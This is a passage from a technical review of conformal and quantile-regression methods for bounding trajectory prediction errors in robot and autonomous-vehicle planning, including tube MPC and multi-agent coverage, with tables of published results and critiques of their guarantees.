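As in CQR, they set C to the k-th smallest of these scores. A new trajectory's score is at most C with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the error is at most C/a_t at every step t simultaneously. A finite bound requires at least (1 − α)/α trajectories, which is 19 for a 95 per cent target, however many steps there are.

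The scale factors a_t matter because errors usually grow with time. Suppose a typical error is 0.2 metres after half a second and 2 metres after three seconds. Without scaling, the largest error nearly always comes from the last step, and if that step needs a 4-metre bound, the same bound applies after half a second. Engineers can instead divide each error by the typical error at its step. If the largest ratio is below 2.2 for 95 per cent of trajectories, the bounds are 0.44 metres after half a second and 4.4 metres after three seconds.

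For a quantile model, *Conformalized Kalman Filters* uses the largest CQR score along the trajectory and adds the resulting correction to the learned bound at every step. The learned bounds can already grow with time, so they partly replace the scale factors.

The benefit of a trajectory score depends on how errors at different steps are related. For six independent Gaussian errors with equal spread, the trajectory score gives bounds of 2.63 standard deviations, practically the same as the 2.64 from the union bound's stricter levels. If all six errors are always equal, the trajectory score gives 1.96, while the union bound still gives 2.64 because it counts the same bad trajectory six times.

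Cleaveland and colleagues' trajectory score lowered joint coverage to 95.6 per cent for the pedestrians and 95.3 per cent for the jet. The regions shrank more for the pedestrians, whose error distributions had longer tails. The stricter levels use a quantile far out in the tail, which is further from the 95 per cent quantile when the tail is longer.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* to check whether controllers for simulated vehicles, drones and other systems could reach an unsafe state. The two methods certified nearly the same level of safety in most tasks, and the union bound did better for a drone moving in two dimensions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to similar error bounds across steps, which made the optimised scale factors almost equal.

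The six Gaussian errors show that equal factors alone don't make the union bound tight. Weakly related errors or short tails would be a better explanation. The test may also have missed some differences, because a larger region changes the result only if it touches an unsafe state.

### Optimising the bounds across steps

Cleaveland and colleagues use numerical optimisation to choose the scale factors that minimise the (1 − α)-quantile of the score, subject to the factors adding up to 1. They do this on a separate part of the calibration data, because tuning the factors on the trajectories that determine C would break exchangeability. When they raised this part from 100 to 400 of the jet's 1,000 trajectories, the regions became slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of coverage rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points because fewer trajectories remained for calibration.

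This choice favours small regions at the early steps. If r_t = C/a_t is the radius at step t, the constraint on the factors gives

C = 1 / (1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T).

Minimising C therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. That suits a planner because the earliest regions matter most for making progress.

Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, subtract an offset r_t from each error instead of multiplying the error by a factor. The score is the largest value of error_t − r_t, and the bound at step t is r_t plus the calibrated correction. To choose the offsets, their optimization program selects a fraction of roughly 1 − α of the trajectories that it can enclose with the smallest total radius. A CQR score for the size of the error has the same form, but replaces r_t, which varies only with the step,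 with a learned bound that depends on the situation.

The table gives their results for a joint target of 95 per cent. Sizes are the total length, area or volume of the regions over all steps, with joint coverage in brackets.

| Data | Steps | Calibration trajectories | Level α/T at each step | Scale factors | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 25 | 500 | 4.12 (99.4%) | 1.05 (95.5%) | 0.88 (95.4%) |
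| Particles, high noise | 25 | 500 | 8.41 (97.6%) | 6.41 (95.5%) | 5.60 (95.6%) |
| Simulated drone | 10 | 200 | 14.95 (100%) | 11.91 (95.2%) | 11.22 (95.5%) |
| Daily Covid-19 cases | 50 | 160 | 165.4 (92.8%) | 220.4 (96.0%) | 186.2 (96.4%) |

On the low-noise particle data, the stricter levels produced regions with 3.9 times the area of those from the scale factors and 4.7 times the area of those from the offsets. The 500 trajectories barely exceed the minimum of 499, so each bound was the largest error recorded at its step.

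A finite bound would have required 999 trajectories, but the Covid-19 data had only 160. The regions had exactly the same length at targets of 85, 90 and 95 per cent, presumably because the software used the largest recorded error where the method requires an infinite bound. This would explain why coverage fell short of 95 per cent.

The offsets gave regions 6 to 16 per cent smaller than the scale factors did. The average reduction over ten targets from 50 to 95 per cent was 14 to 17 per cent on each dataset. The difference for the drone at 95 per cent is small compared with variation between random splits of the data.

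On the particle data, Pang and Margellos used half of the calibration set to choose the offsets but only a tenth to choose the scale factors, because optimising the scale factors on more data was too slow. This difference may account for part of the gap. Even with only a tenth of the set, the scale factors for a 90 per cent target took more than 9,000 seconds to compute on the high-noise data, compared with 0.12 seconds for the offsets.

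Total size also favours the offsets, since their program minimises the sum of the radii. Large regions at late steps dominate the total, so it doesn't show which method leaves more room at early steps.

### Why a trajectory counts as one example

Only whole trajectories from separate drives can be treated as exchangeable, not the steps within them, so the 1,000 errors in ten trajectories of 100 steps should not all be ranked together.

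In an extreme case, the error is constant within each trajectory but differs between trajectories. For a 95 per cent bound, pooled calibration takes the 951st smallest of the 1,000 errors, which is the error of the worst trajectory. A new trajectory exceeds this bound with probability 1/11, so coverage is 91 per cent instead of 95.

At the opposite extreme, all the errors are independent. Pooling then gives the right coverage at each step, which is all it is designed to do, but all 100 steps of a new trajectory stay within their bounds only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

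*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) compared trajectory-wise calibration with pooling on a quantile model from materials modelling rather than robotics. The model predicts the stress in a soft material as it deforms, and a trajectory is one test in which a specimen is stretched step by step. Bahmani trained the model on 15 simulated tests, then calculated corrections from calibration sets of different sizes, with ten random draws for each size. Trajectory-wise calibration gave larger corrections than pooling.

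This was to be expected, because the largest score in a test is at least as high as every other score. The comparison measured the size of the corrections and not the resulting coverage, so it can't separate the effect of related steps from the effect of the stricter goal of covering a whole test.

Trajectory-wise calibration can be difficult with real data. For tissue from pig heart valves, Bahmani had only four kinds of loading test for training and calibration, and randomly assigned 80 per cent of the data from each to training and 20 per cent to calibration. Calibration points probably lay next to training points on the same curve, which would make their scores too low. Bahmani attributes the intervals being slightly too narrow in places to limited data, but the split may have contributed.

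Engineers sometimes have a single long recording instead of many separate trajectories. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, divide such a series into overlapping windows. To score a window, they divide the squared error at each forecast step by the recent average squared error at that step, then average the results over all steps. In calibration, they give more weight to windows that began in similar situations. The method assumes that the statistical behaviour of the series doesn't change over time. Its coverage is approximate, and the error depends on how strongly the windows are related.

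An average is less convenient for a planner than a maximum, because it allows a large error at one step if the other errors are small. For six independent Gaussian errors with known spread, the 95 per cent region from an average has about half the volume of the region from the stricter levels. However, it extends 3.55 standard deviations at each step instead of 2.64, and a planner that checks each step separately must allow for the full 3.55.

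### Several agents

When several other cars are nearby, all of their regions have to hold. Let γ now stand for the allowed chance that at least one of N agents leaves its region at a given step. Muthali and colleagues give each agent a miss rate of

α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N).

If the misses are independent, all N regions hold with probability (1 − α)^N = 1 − γ. The union bound gives α = γ/N instead and requires no assumption about how the agents' misses are related.

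For γ = 0.05 and three agents, the independence formula gives a miss rate of 0.01695 per agent, and the union bound gives 0.01667. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, assuming independence reduces the margin by about 6 millimetres. The assumption doesn't become much more useful with more agents, because at γ = 0.05 the formula's miss rate is never more than 2.6 per cent above the union bound's γ/N.

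The independence assumption is doubtful. Muthali and colleagues reason that drivers' future actions are independent given the past, because drivers act only on what they have already seen. But over three seconds, drivers also respond to each other. If one car brakes unexpectedly, the car behind it probably will too. When misses coincide like this, joint coverage is higher than the formula predicts.

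Assuming independence is harmful when one agent's miss rules out another's, as when two cars meet at a narrow gap and the forecaster expects both to wait, but one of them goes. If the misses of three agents never coincide, their rates add up to 3 × 0.01695, or 5.09 per cent. A false assumption of independence therefore does very little harm here, but it also brings very little benefit.

The union bound also still applies when the system corrects its bounds during operation. Methods that do this control the long-run share of steps in which a region fails, and these shares add up like probabilities. If each of three regions fails in at most 1.667 per cent of steps, then at most 5 per cent of steps have any failure. The independence formula requires the correct probability for each agent at the given moment, which a long-run average doesn't provide.

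Three agents and six steps make 18 bounds. Dividing a total miss rate of 5 per cent equally among them leaves 0.28 per cent for each, and a finite bound then requires at least 359 recorded scenes. If each scene instead counts as one example, scored by its largest scaled error over all agents and steps, 19 scenes are enough. The hardest agent to predict tends to determine the score, so an erratic cyclist could widen the margin around a parked van unless the scale factors or the quantile model distinguish between them.

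## Two planning systems built on quantile bounds

In 2020, Fan and colleagues built a planner that uses quantile regression to bound how far a machine will stray from its own planned path. In 2023, Muthali and colleagues built one that bounds the movements of surrounding vehicles. These were early attempts to run a forecaster, a quantile model and a planner together in a loop, and both groups claimed stronger guarantees than their proofs support. Later planners still use regions learned from data, but they calibrate them differently and have different guarantees.

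### A tube around the planned path

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by replanning at every time step. The controller uses a model of the machine to find the sequence of controls for the next few seconds that minimizes an objective function while satisfying constraints such as staying on the road. It applies only the first control, measures where the machine ended up, and solves the problem again from there.

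A car turning left never follows its planned arc exactly, because roads are bumpy and models are imperfect. *Tube MPC* therefore uses a planner to choose a reference path with a simple model, and a tracking controller to keep steering the car back towards that path. The tube is the region around the reference path that the car should stay in, and the planner keeps the whole tube clear of danger.

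Fan and colleagues learn the tube from recorded runs, whereas engineers traditionally derive it from a limit on the disturbances. Each pair of successive time steps gives one training example, which consists of the machine's distance from its reference at both steps. A neural network takes the current distance, the reference state, the planned control and the time, and predicts a quantile of the next distance. If the machine moves in several dimensions, the network predicts one tube width for each.

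To plan ahead, the controller feeds each predicted width back into the network as the next input. As an invented example, suppose the network has learned that, on a steady arc, the next width is 0.8 times the current width plus 0.1 metres. If the car is now 0.2 metres from its reference, the widths for the next three steps are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.35 metres. They level off at 0.5 metres, where the tracking controller removes as much error as the disturbances add. The real network's predictions also depend on the planned motion, so the planner can slow the car if that makes the tube narrow enough to fit through a tight gap.

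### Keeping tubes nested and widening them in unfamiliar situations

The planner needs the tube's predicted width to be monotonic, meaning that a wider tube now never produces a narrower one later. Otherwise, finding the car closer to its reference than expected might increase the room it needs. Fan and colleagues encourage monotonicity by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network's divergence is negative. The divergence is the sum of the rates at which each predicted width changes with the present width in the same dimension.

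A non-negative divergence is the condition the planner needs when the tube has one width, but it is too weak when the tube has two. If one predicted width falls at a rate of 0.2 while the other rises at a rate of 0.5, the divergence is 0.3 and the penalty is zero, even though one side of the tube behaves wrongly. The proof that tubes stay nested does not account for this case. The gap may not matter much in practice, because the penalty dropped to zero during the first pass through the training data, and removing the penalty made no noticeable difference to the results.

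The pinball loss can't train the network on situations missing from the data, so Fan and colleagues also add an output that they train to be close to zero on all the training examples. A penalty on its weights stops it from reaching zero by ignoring its inputs, so it tends to grow as situations become less familiar. The planner multiplies the predicted width by one plus a multiple of this output, up to a maximum width. Fan and colleagues chose the multiple and the maximum by hand.

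### What a valid plan must satisfy

At every step of the horizon, the whole tube must lie inside the safe set, the states that the engineers consider acceptable. The plan must also end in a state that the reference can hold, such as hovering in place for a drone, and the tube must not grow while the reference stays there. These end conditions make it possible to extend a plan by another step without leaving the safe set.

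Fan and colleagues tried three versions of the system. The simplest centres the tube on the reference, which wastes space if the machine strays in a predictable direction. For example, a car that always runs 0.4 metres wide in a bend, give or take 0.1 metres, needs a tube extending 0.5 metres to each side. Another version predicts the average tracking error with a separate network and centres the tube on the corrected path, so for this car the tube needs to extend only 0.1 metres to each side. The last version also learns the machine's dynamics and the tracking controller from data.

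### Tests on simulated machines

The main test system was a triple integrator, a simulated point moving in a plane, with controls that change its acceleration. The planner's reference model left out the acceleration, so the tube had to account for the difference. Fan and colleagues collected about 100 episodes of about 100 steps with random controls, then used the planner to steer the point through a field of round obstacles, planning 20 to 30 steps ahead.

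Tubes centred on the corrected path were tighter than those centred on the reference. They also allowed more aggressive driving, because the reference could cut through an obstacle as long as the predicted motion went around it. When the system learned everything from data, the tube grew over time, but replanning from the measured state at every step still got the point through narrow gaps. The paper illustrates these results with example paths and gives no success rates.

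Fan and colleagues also compared a learned 95 per cent bound with one they calculated from the known noise. The learned bound was slightly lower, which they attribute to the training data rarely containing worst-case noise. The calculated bound assumes that the noise pushes in the same direction at its 95 per cent limit on every step. If the noise is independent between steps, the chance of this happening ten times in a row is less than one in a million billion. A correct 95 per cent quantile should therefore be lower than the calculated bound, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the learned bound has the right coverage.

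The ablation study, which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes, is more informative. Fan and colleagues trained networks at several quantile levels on 400 episodes and measured how often the errors in 100 new episodes exceeded the bounds. For networks with the unfamiliarity term, this happened at close to the intended rates, and they did better than networks without it. The term helped most when there were few training episodes, because it widened the tube.

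Because the quantile bounds neural networks learn tend to be too low, widening the tube by a constant percentage might also have helped. The study didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from recognising unfamiliar situations.

The largest test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose motion was described by 12 state variables. The planner used a much simpler model with only position and velocity. In plots of ten 200-step episodes, the width of the 90 per cent bounds adapts to the motion. Fan and colleagues give no coverage rate for the drone and left tests on real hardware for later.

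### Does one valid plan guarantee the next?

A planner is *recursively feasible* if having a valid plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. Fan and colleagues' main theorem is that a planning problem with a solution at the start has one at every later step, and that the constraints hold with probability τ at each step.

The proof reuses the old plan. The planner drops the step it has just carried out and adds one at the end, where the reference stays at its final state. This shifted plan is valid if its tube fits inside the old one. Monotonicity ensures that it does, provided the machine is no further from the reference than predicted in the old plan.

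In the example above, the planner predicted widths of 0.26 metres for the next step and 0.31 metres for the step after. If the car is then 0.24 metres from the reference, the new width for the following step is 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.29 metres, so the old plan still works. If the car is 0.35 metres away, the new width is 0.38 metres. A plan that passed a wall with 0.31 metres to spare now breaks the constraints, and the planner may not find another.

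In the proof, the new tube lies inside the old one only with probability τ, but the theorem omits this condition and claims feasibility at all later steps. The argument supports feasibility only at the next step, with probability τ. With τ = 0.95, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure grows by five percentage points per step, so after 20 steps it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Most departures from the predicted width would probably be harmless because another valid plan exists, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

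The algorithm also lets the planner reuse the old plan's predicted width instead of measuring the distance again. The shifted plan then has the same tube as before and stays valid whatever the machine does. Fan and colleagues permit this only while the machine is inside the predicted tube, since otherwise the planner would be protecting a region the machine has left. Reusing the width ensures that the planner has a plan, but that plan could still be unsafe.

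The claim that the constraints hold with probability τ at each step has a similar weakness. The quantile result covers a single step that starts from a known width. Over several steps, the network receives its own bounds as inputs, so the permitted miss rates add up, as they do for other models that reuse their one-step predictions as inputs. Actual coverage could be much higher, because most errors are well below the bound that the network receives. Fan and colleagues also did not correct the bounds with held-out data, so any shortfall in coverage from training remains.

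### How later tube planners calibrate

Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, assigns one score to each complete error trajectory in held-out data. The method requires the region at each step to contain the previous region plus whatever remains of a one-step error, rather than encouraging nested tubes with a penalty. Engineers can check this requirement exactly for simple shapes such as boxes. In the paper's test, the calibrated regions failed the check at first, and Calafiore enlarged them until they passed.

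The test simulated a point moving along a line, with 2,500 calibration trajectories and a horizon of 15 steps. With 95 per cent confidence, a new error trajectory had at most a 4.7 per cent chance of leaving the tube. When disturbances at different steps were strongly related, 3.9 per cent of error trajectories left the trajectory-based tube, compared with 0.8 per cent for a tube that used a stricter level at each step. Before the enlargement, the trajectory-based tube's margins were 35.5 per cent smaller in total.

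The smaller tube made little difference to the driving, though. Neither tube led to a failure in 40 runs of 35 steps, and the average costs differed by 0.7 per cent. The planner found a valid plan from 407 of 475 starting states with the trajectory-based tube and from 395 with the stricter levels.

Calafiore proves feasibility one step at a time and adds up the risks, so the chance of a failure within T updates is at most T times the chance of leaving the tube. At 4.7 per cent per update, this bound exceeds 100 per cent after 21 updates, including in the 35-step runs. For indefinite safety, Calafiore proposes a backup controller that can handle every disturbance up to a hard limit, plus a constraint that keeps the machine within the backup's reach. This requires the disturbances to have a hard limit, which the noise in the paper's test did not have.

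A planner doesn't need to add up risks if its margins cover the entire run. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the margins on error trajectories as long as the run. At each step, the planner continues from the reference state it had planned, not from the machine's measured state. The old plan therefore stays valid whatever disturbances occur, and a single probability covers the state constraints at every step of the run. However, engineers must fix the length of the run in advance and collect calibration trajectories of that length. The measured state still affects the tracking controller and the planner's objective, but the margins can't shrink after a stretch of small errors.

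Other recent planning papers also qualify their feasibility claims. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) proves only that feasibility holds with high probability, for linear systems whose parameters the controller must estimate. In *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the planning problem always has a solution if the planner may relax its constraints for a penalty. Without relaxation, a solution is guaranteed only if the latest error stayed inside the learned set.

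The proofs by Calafiore and by Vogel and colleagues require linear systems, where the tracking error develops the same way whichever path the planner chooses. A quadrotor's tracking error depends on how it is flying, and Calafiore leaves a full theory for such systems as an open problem. These methods therefore don't directly replace the learned tube in the setting Fan and colleagues had in mind.

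### Bounding what other drivers do

The system by Muthali and colleagues bounds the controls that other drivers will use and works out where those controls could take their cars. It repeats the following steps every half second:

1. Trajectron++, a neural forecaster, takes four seconds of each car's past motion and predicts its acceleration and turning rate over the next three seconds, along with the spread of these predictions.
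2. Linear quantile models convert the spread into a lower and an upper bound on the error of each prediction.
3. Rolling Risk Control, the feedback method described earlier, widens or narrows the resulting intervals.
4. Reachability analysis finds all the places that each car could reach using controls inside its intervals.
5. The planner looks for a path that avoids these places.
6. The system compares the controls that the cars actually used with the intervals it predicted three seconds earlier, then updates the corrections and the quantile models.

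Sensors can't observe another driver's pedals and steering wheel, so the system estimates the controls from changes in the car's motion, which amplifies measurement errors. For example, an acceleration calculated from three positions half a second apart, each accurate to within 10 centimetres, could be wrong by up to 1.6 metres per second squared. The quantile models can't distinguish this noise from forecast error, so they would widen the intervals to cover both.

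Bounding the controls produces regions that match how cars move. A car can't slide sideways, so the region half a second ahead is narrow. But uncertainty about the controls makes the uncertainty in position grow quickly. If the acceleration is uncertain by 2 metres per second squared in either direction, the position along the lane is uncertain by 0.25 metres after half a second and by 9 metres after three seconds. At 15 metres per second, an uncertainty of 0.2 radians per second in the turning rate adds about 13 metres to each side of the region after three seconds.

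The reachability step uses the Hamilton–Jacobi method, which solves a differential equation for a function that is negative at the states a car can reach and positive elsewhere. Because the intervals differ between time steps, the system solves the equation for half a second at a time, starting each stage from the region found in the previous one. Each region contains every place the car could have reached by that time, so the regions only grow. The ego vehicle can still drive through a place that another car could reach only later, as long as it leaves before then.

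### Two earlier methods for comparison

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) also combines Trajectron++ with reachability analysis, but takes the control intervals directly from the forecaster's Gaussian. The system keeps a confidence value between a lower limit and 1. When a driver does something to which the forecast gave a low probability, the confidence falls. The system divides the variance by the confidence, so a confidence of 0.25 doubles the width of the intervals. In one simulated example with a car making a U-turn, this revealed a possible collision two seconds earlier. The method has no coverage guarantee because it adjusts to unlikely actions without counting how often the driver's controls fall outside the intervals.

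In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) designed a warning system. They calibrate it only on situations that turned out to be dangerous, and set the warning threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of such situations. A share of 5 per cent requires about 20 dangerous examples. The guarantee assumes that each new dangerous situation is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Muthali and colleagues turned these warnings into regions to avoid. Unlike reachable regions, these regions do not account for how a car can move.

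### Coverage on recorded traffic

Muthali and colleagues tested all three methods on 100 random scenes from nuScenes, using the first 13 seconds of each scene for calibration and the remaining 5.5 seconds for predictions. The goal was for all three cars nearest the ego vehicle to be inside their regions at the same time in 95 per cent of cases. In the table, "Gaussian" is the method with the confidence value and "warning" is the one adapted from the warning system.

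| Seconds ahead | Coverage, Gaussian (%) | Coverage, warning (%) | Coverage, quantile (%) | Area, Gaussian (m²) | Area, warning (m²) | Area, quantile (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.6 | 100 | 96.4 | 57 | 425 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 85.4 | 100 | 96.2 | 320 | 523 | 157 |
| 1.5 | 81.6 | 100 | 96.8 | 886 | 683 | 462 |
| 2.0 | 84.2 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 2,060 | 1,097 | 1,078 |
| 2.5 | 86.8 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 3,259 | 1,426 | 2,150 |
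| 3.0 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 4,285 | 1,814 | 3,713 |

The Gaussian method had larger regions than the quantile method at every step, yet it had lower coverage. This is the strongest result in the paper because widening or narrowing all the intervals wouldn't produce it. The quantile method must have been better at putting the space where it was needed. The same pattern held on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, although the Gaussian method came much closer to the target there, with coverage between 93.7 and 98.1 per cent.

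The quantile method's regions were less than a tenth the size of the warning method's at half a second, but twice the size at three seconds. An area of 3,713 square metres is about half a football pitch. The forecaster had no lane map, so one with a map might allow smaller regions.

The warning method's high coverage at early steps may partly reflect too little data. With three cars, the allowed miss rate for each car is about 1.7 per cent. A finite conformal bound at that level requires at least 58 examples, but thirteen seconds at two steps per second provide only 26 examples per car.

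### Planning in replayed traffic

Muthali and colleagues tested planning in a simulator on 200 random Waymo scenes. Each method calibrated for seven seconds and then controlled the ego vehicle for three. The goal was the recorded driver's position at the end of the scene. None of the earlier methods came with a planner, so all three used the one Muthali and colleagues had built.

| Method | Progress to the goal | Scenes with a collision | Closest distance to another car, relative to the recorded driver |
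|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 49.4% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Warning | 30.5% | 0.5% | 1.63 |
| Quantile | 54.4% | 0% | 1.51 |

The quantile method made the most progress, but its lead over the Gaussian method is small given the margin of error of about three percentage points on each figure. Both methods were far more cautious than the recorded drivers, who by definition made 100 per cent progress. The small regions at early steps probably explain why both methods did better than the warning method. The warning method had its single collision when a very large region forced the planner into a sharp evasive manoeuvre.

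Zero collisions in 200 scenes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5 per cent per scene, at 95 per cent confidence. Each scene lasted only three seconds. If no path reached the goal, for example because the regions were too large, the planner chose the path that ended closest to it.

The other cars replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the ego vehicle. This can make a planner look worse than it is, because a replayed car doesn't brake for a vehicle that drives more slowly than the recorded driver did, but it can also make a planner look better, because the replayed cars don't change speed or swerve in response to an unusual manoeuvre. So the collision rates are weak evidence of how safe the system would be in real traffic.

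Muthali and colleagues also demonstrated the method on Boeing vehicles. As an aircraft approached to land, the system predicted the region a ground vehicle could reach and warned if that region touched the runway. The paper describes this as a case study and gives no error rates.

### What calibration added

An appendix compares the quantile method on the Waymo data with and without Rolling Risk Control.

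| Seconds ahead | Coverage without correction (%) | Coverage with correction (%) | Area without correction (m²) | Area with correction (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 42 | 61 |
| 1.0 | 88.7 | 98.6 | 153 | 246 |
| 1.5 | 83.9 | 98.0 | 406 | 655 |
| 2.0 | 81.7 | 96.7 | 815 | 1,361 |
| 2.5 | 81.8 | 96.5 | 1,434 | 2,422 |
| 3.0 | 80.0 | 96.5 | 2,300 | 3,885 |

Without the correction, at least one of the three cars was outside its region at three seconds in a fifth of cases. The correction reduced this to 3.5 per cent by making the regions 69 per cent larger.

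The runs were too short for the online guarantee to explain these good results. The system waits three seconds before its first update, which leaves about 20 updates in the 13 seconds of calibration on nuScenes and about eight in the seven seconds on Waymo. At a miss rate of 1.7 per cent, correct intervals would miss about once in 59 steps, so a typical calibration period would contain no misses.

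At this rate, it takes 58 hits, or 29 seconds, to undo the widening caused by one miss, which is longer than a nuScenes scene of 18.5 seconds. The published algorithm starts the quantile models with random weights, so early misses are likely. If it restarted in every scene, those misses would have widened the intervals for the rest of the scene, which could explain why coverage stayed above the target.

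### A long-run average is not a present probability

Muthali and colleagues state that, given everything known so far, the next interval will contain the true control with probability at least 1 − α minus a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows. For Rolling Risk Control, Feldman and colleagues prove only that the share of misses approaches α over a long run, which can happen even if misses are frequent at a busy junction.

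There is another gap in the step from controls to positions. The paper assigns the same probability to a car's position as to each control interval, but the position after three seconds depends on all six preceding intervals. If each interval may fail in 1.7 per cent of cases, at least one of the six could fail in up to 10 per cent. For three cars, the chance of at least one failure could reach 31 per cent, compared with the paper's 5 per cent.

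Measured misses were far below this limit. Reachability analysis allows for the worst combination of controls, such as braking as hard as the intervals permit for the full three seconds, so a car whose controls briefly fall outside one interval usually remains inside the region. The coverage is therefore largely due to the size of the regions, and a planner that converts controls into positions less conservatively might not achieve it.

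Some later planners avoid the conversion by bounding position errors directly, as does CoCoNav, the crowd planner described earlier. CoCoNav's guarantee also accounts for moments when no safe manoeuvre exists, whereas Muthali and colleagues' guarantee has no term for the case where the planner finds no path.

Other planners went back to calibrating before the vehicle sets off, an approach Lindemann and colleagues describe in their survey. A large calibration set solves the problem of having only 26 steps, but the guarantee again requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, an assumption that Muthali and colleagues set out to avoid.

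## Average coverage and coverage in the situation at hand

Calibration guarantees coverage only on average, even when each new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Suppose a calibrated bound with a 90 per cent target covers 95 per cent of errors on straight roads and 70 per cent at junctions. If straight roads make up 80 per cent of cases and junctions 20 per cent, average coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. The bound therefore meets its target even though it fails in 30 per cent of cases at junctions.

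### Why one correction cannot fix both

Let the bound limit how far short of the forecast point the other car can end up. If the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres on straight roads and 2 metres at junctions, the coverages above correspond to these bounds:

| | Straight road | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Bound after calibration | 0.49 m | 1.05 m |
| Bound that covers 90 per cent | 0.38 m | 2.56 m |

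The junction bound is 1.51 metres too low. Adding 1.51 metres everywhere would fix it, but would also raise the straight-road bound to 2 metres, about five times what is needed, and average coverage to 98 per cent. CQR wouldn't produce this correction, because average coverage is already on target.

CQR adds the same constant c to every fitted quantile q(x), so coverage in situation x is the probability that the prediction error there is at most q(x) + c. If the quantile model is off by the same amount everywhere, c can correct it, and coverage is then equal everywhere. A constant can't correct a model that is off by different amounts in different situations, so how uneven coverage is depends on the quantile model's accuracy.

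Choosing a model for its small bounds can worsen coverage in the hardest situations. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) gives an example in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and x. A bound of 0.9x covers 90 per cent of outcomes at every value of x, and its average size is 0.45. A bound of x up to x = 0.9 and zero beyond it also covers 90 per cent of outcomes overall, with an average size of only 0.405. This second bound covers every outcome in the easier situations but none in the hardest tenth, where x is above 0.9.

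### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, a method would give 90 per cent coverage in every situation, whatever the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that, with finite data, any such method must produce intervals of infinite expected length in almost every situation. The only exceptions are situations that recur exactly with positive probability, such as a category in a short list.

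To see why, suppose a narrow range of speeds accounts for one approach in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 approaches has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of them, so the data almost always look the same whether the errors in that range are 1 metre or 100 metres. A method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage in both cases must therefore set a bound of at least 100 metres there for about 90 per cent of calibration sets, even if the errors are 1 metre. The same argument works for 1,000 metres or any other distance, and for any other narrow range, so the bound must be infinite for about 90 per cent of calibration sets.

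A weaker goal is to cover every group of situations that makes up at least a share p of all cases. Engineers can achieve this by lowering the overall miss rate to α × p, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most α. For α = 5 per cent and p = 10 per cent, this requires 99.5 per cent average coverage, which widens a Gaussian interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on each side. Barber and colleagues prove that, when situations vary continuously, no method can do substantially better.

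Coverage is hard to guarantee for "every group" because that includes groups nobody would think of in advance. In a large pool of recorded approaches, no two situations are exactly alike, so the situations with the worst tenth of errors also form a group. The bound must therefore cover 95 per cent of those errors.

Engineers can get useful guarantees if they fix a limited set of groups in advance, or if they can assume that similar situations have similar errors. Liu and colleagues study a simple method based on the second assumption, which takes the quantile of the recorded errors in situations close to the present one. If the true quantile changes smoothly with d inputs, the expected squared error of this estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of recorded errors. Reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data with two inputs and 100,000 times as much with eight.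 No method can improve on this rate without further assumptions, and if the quantile can change abruptly, the estimate's error can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

### A separate correction for each group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate the junctions separately. Engineers apply the CQR rule within each group, replacing n with the number of calibration approaches in that group. A new junction approach is exchangeable with the recorded junction approaches, so coverage at junctions is at least 1 − α.

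In the example, this lowers the straight-road bound by 0.11 metres and raises the junction bound by 1.51 metres. The average bound grows from 0.60 to 0.82 metres, but it would grow to 2.12 metres if the planner added 1.51 metres everywhere.

The quantile model can still train on all the data, but the calibration set has to be divided among the groups. About 20 of 99 calibration approaches would come from junctions, so the standard deviation of junction coverage between calibration sets would be about 6 percentage points instead of 3. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups. At a 90 per cent target, each group needs at least nine approaches for a finite correction, or 9,216 in total.

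*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* tested separate calibration on a simulated research vehicle whose four wheels steer, drive and brake independently. The researchers simulated 15 manoeuvres on each of 222 road segments measured in Braunschweig, Germany, with ten settings for faults in the steering and drive. They kept 4,000 of the resulting 33,300 runs for calibration and another 4,000 for testing. They used CQR to bound how far the vehicle strays sideways from its planned path, and formed two groups by whether the lane's curvature exceeded 0.003 per metre (a bend radius of about 330 metres).

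| Coverage (%), target 90 | All runs | Low curvature | High curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction | 90.8 | 94.3 | 84.8 |
| One correction per group | 90.6 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

With a single correction for all lanes, the bound missed 15.2 per cent of outcomes on the more curved lanes, about 1.5 times the intended rate. Calibrating the groups separately removed nearly all of the difference between them. This made intervals shorter on straighter lanes and longer on curved ones, but did not shorten them overall.

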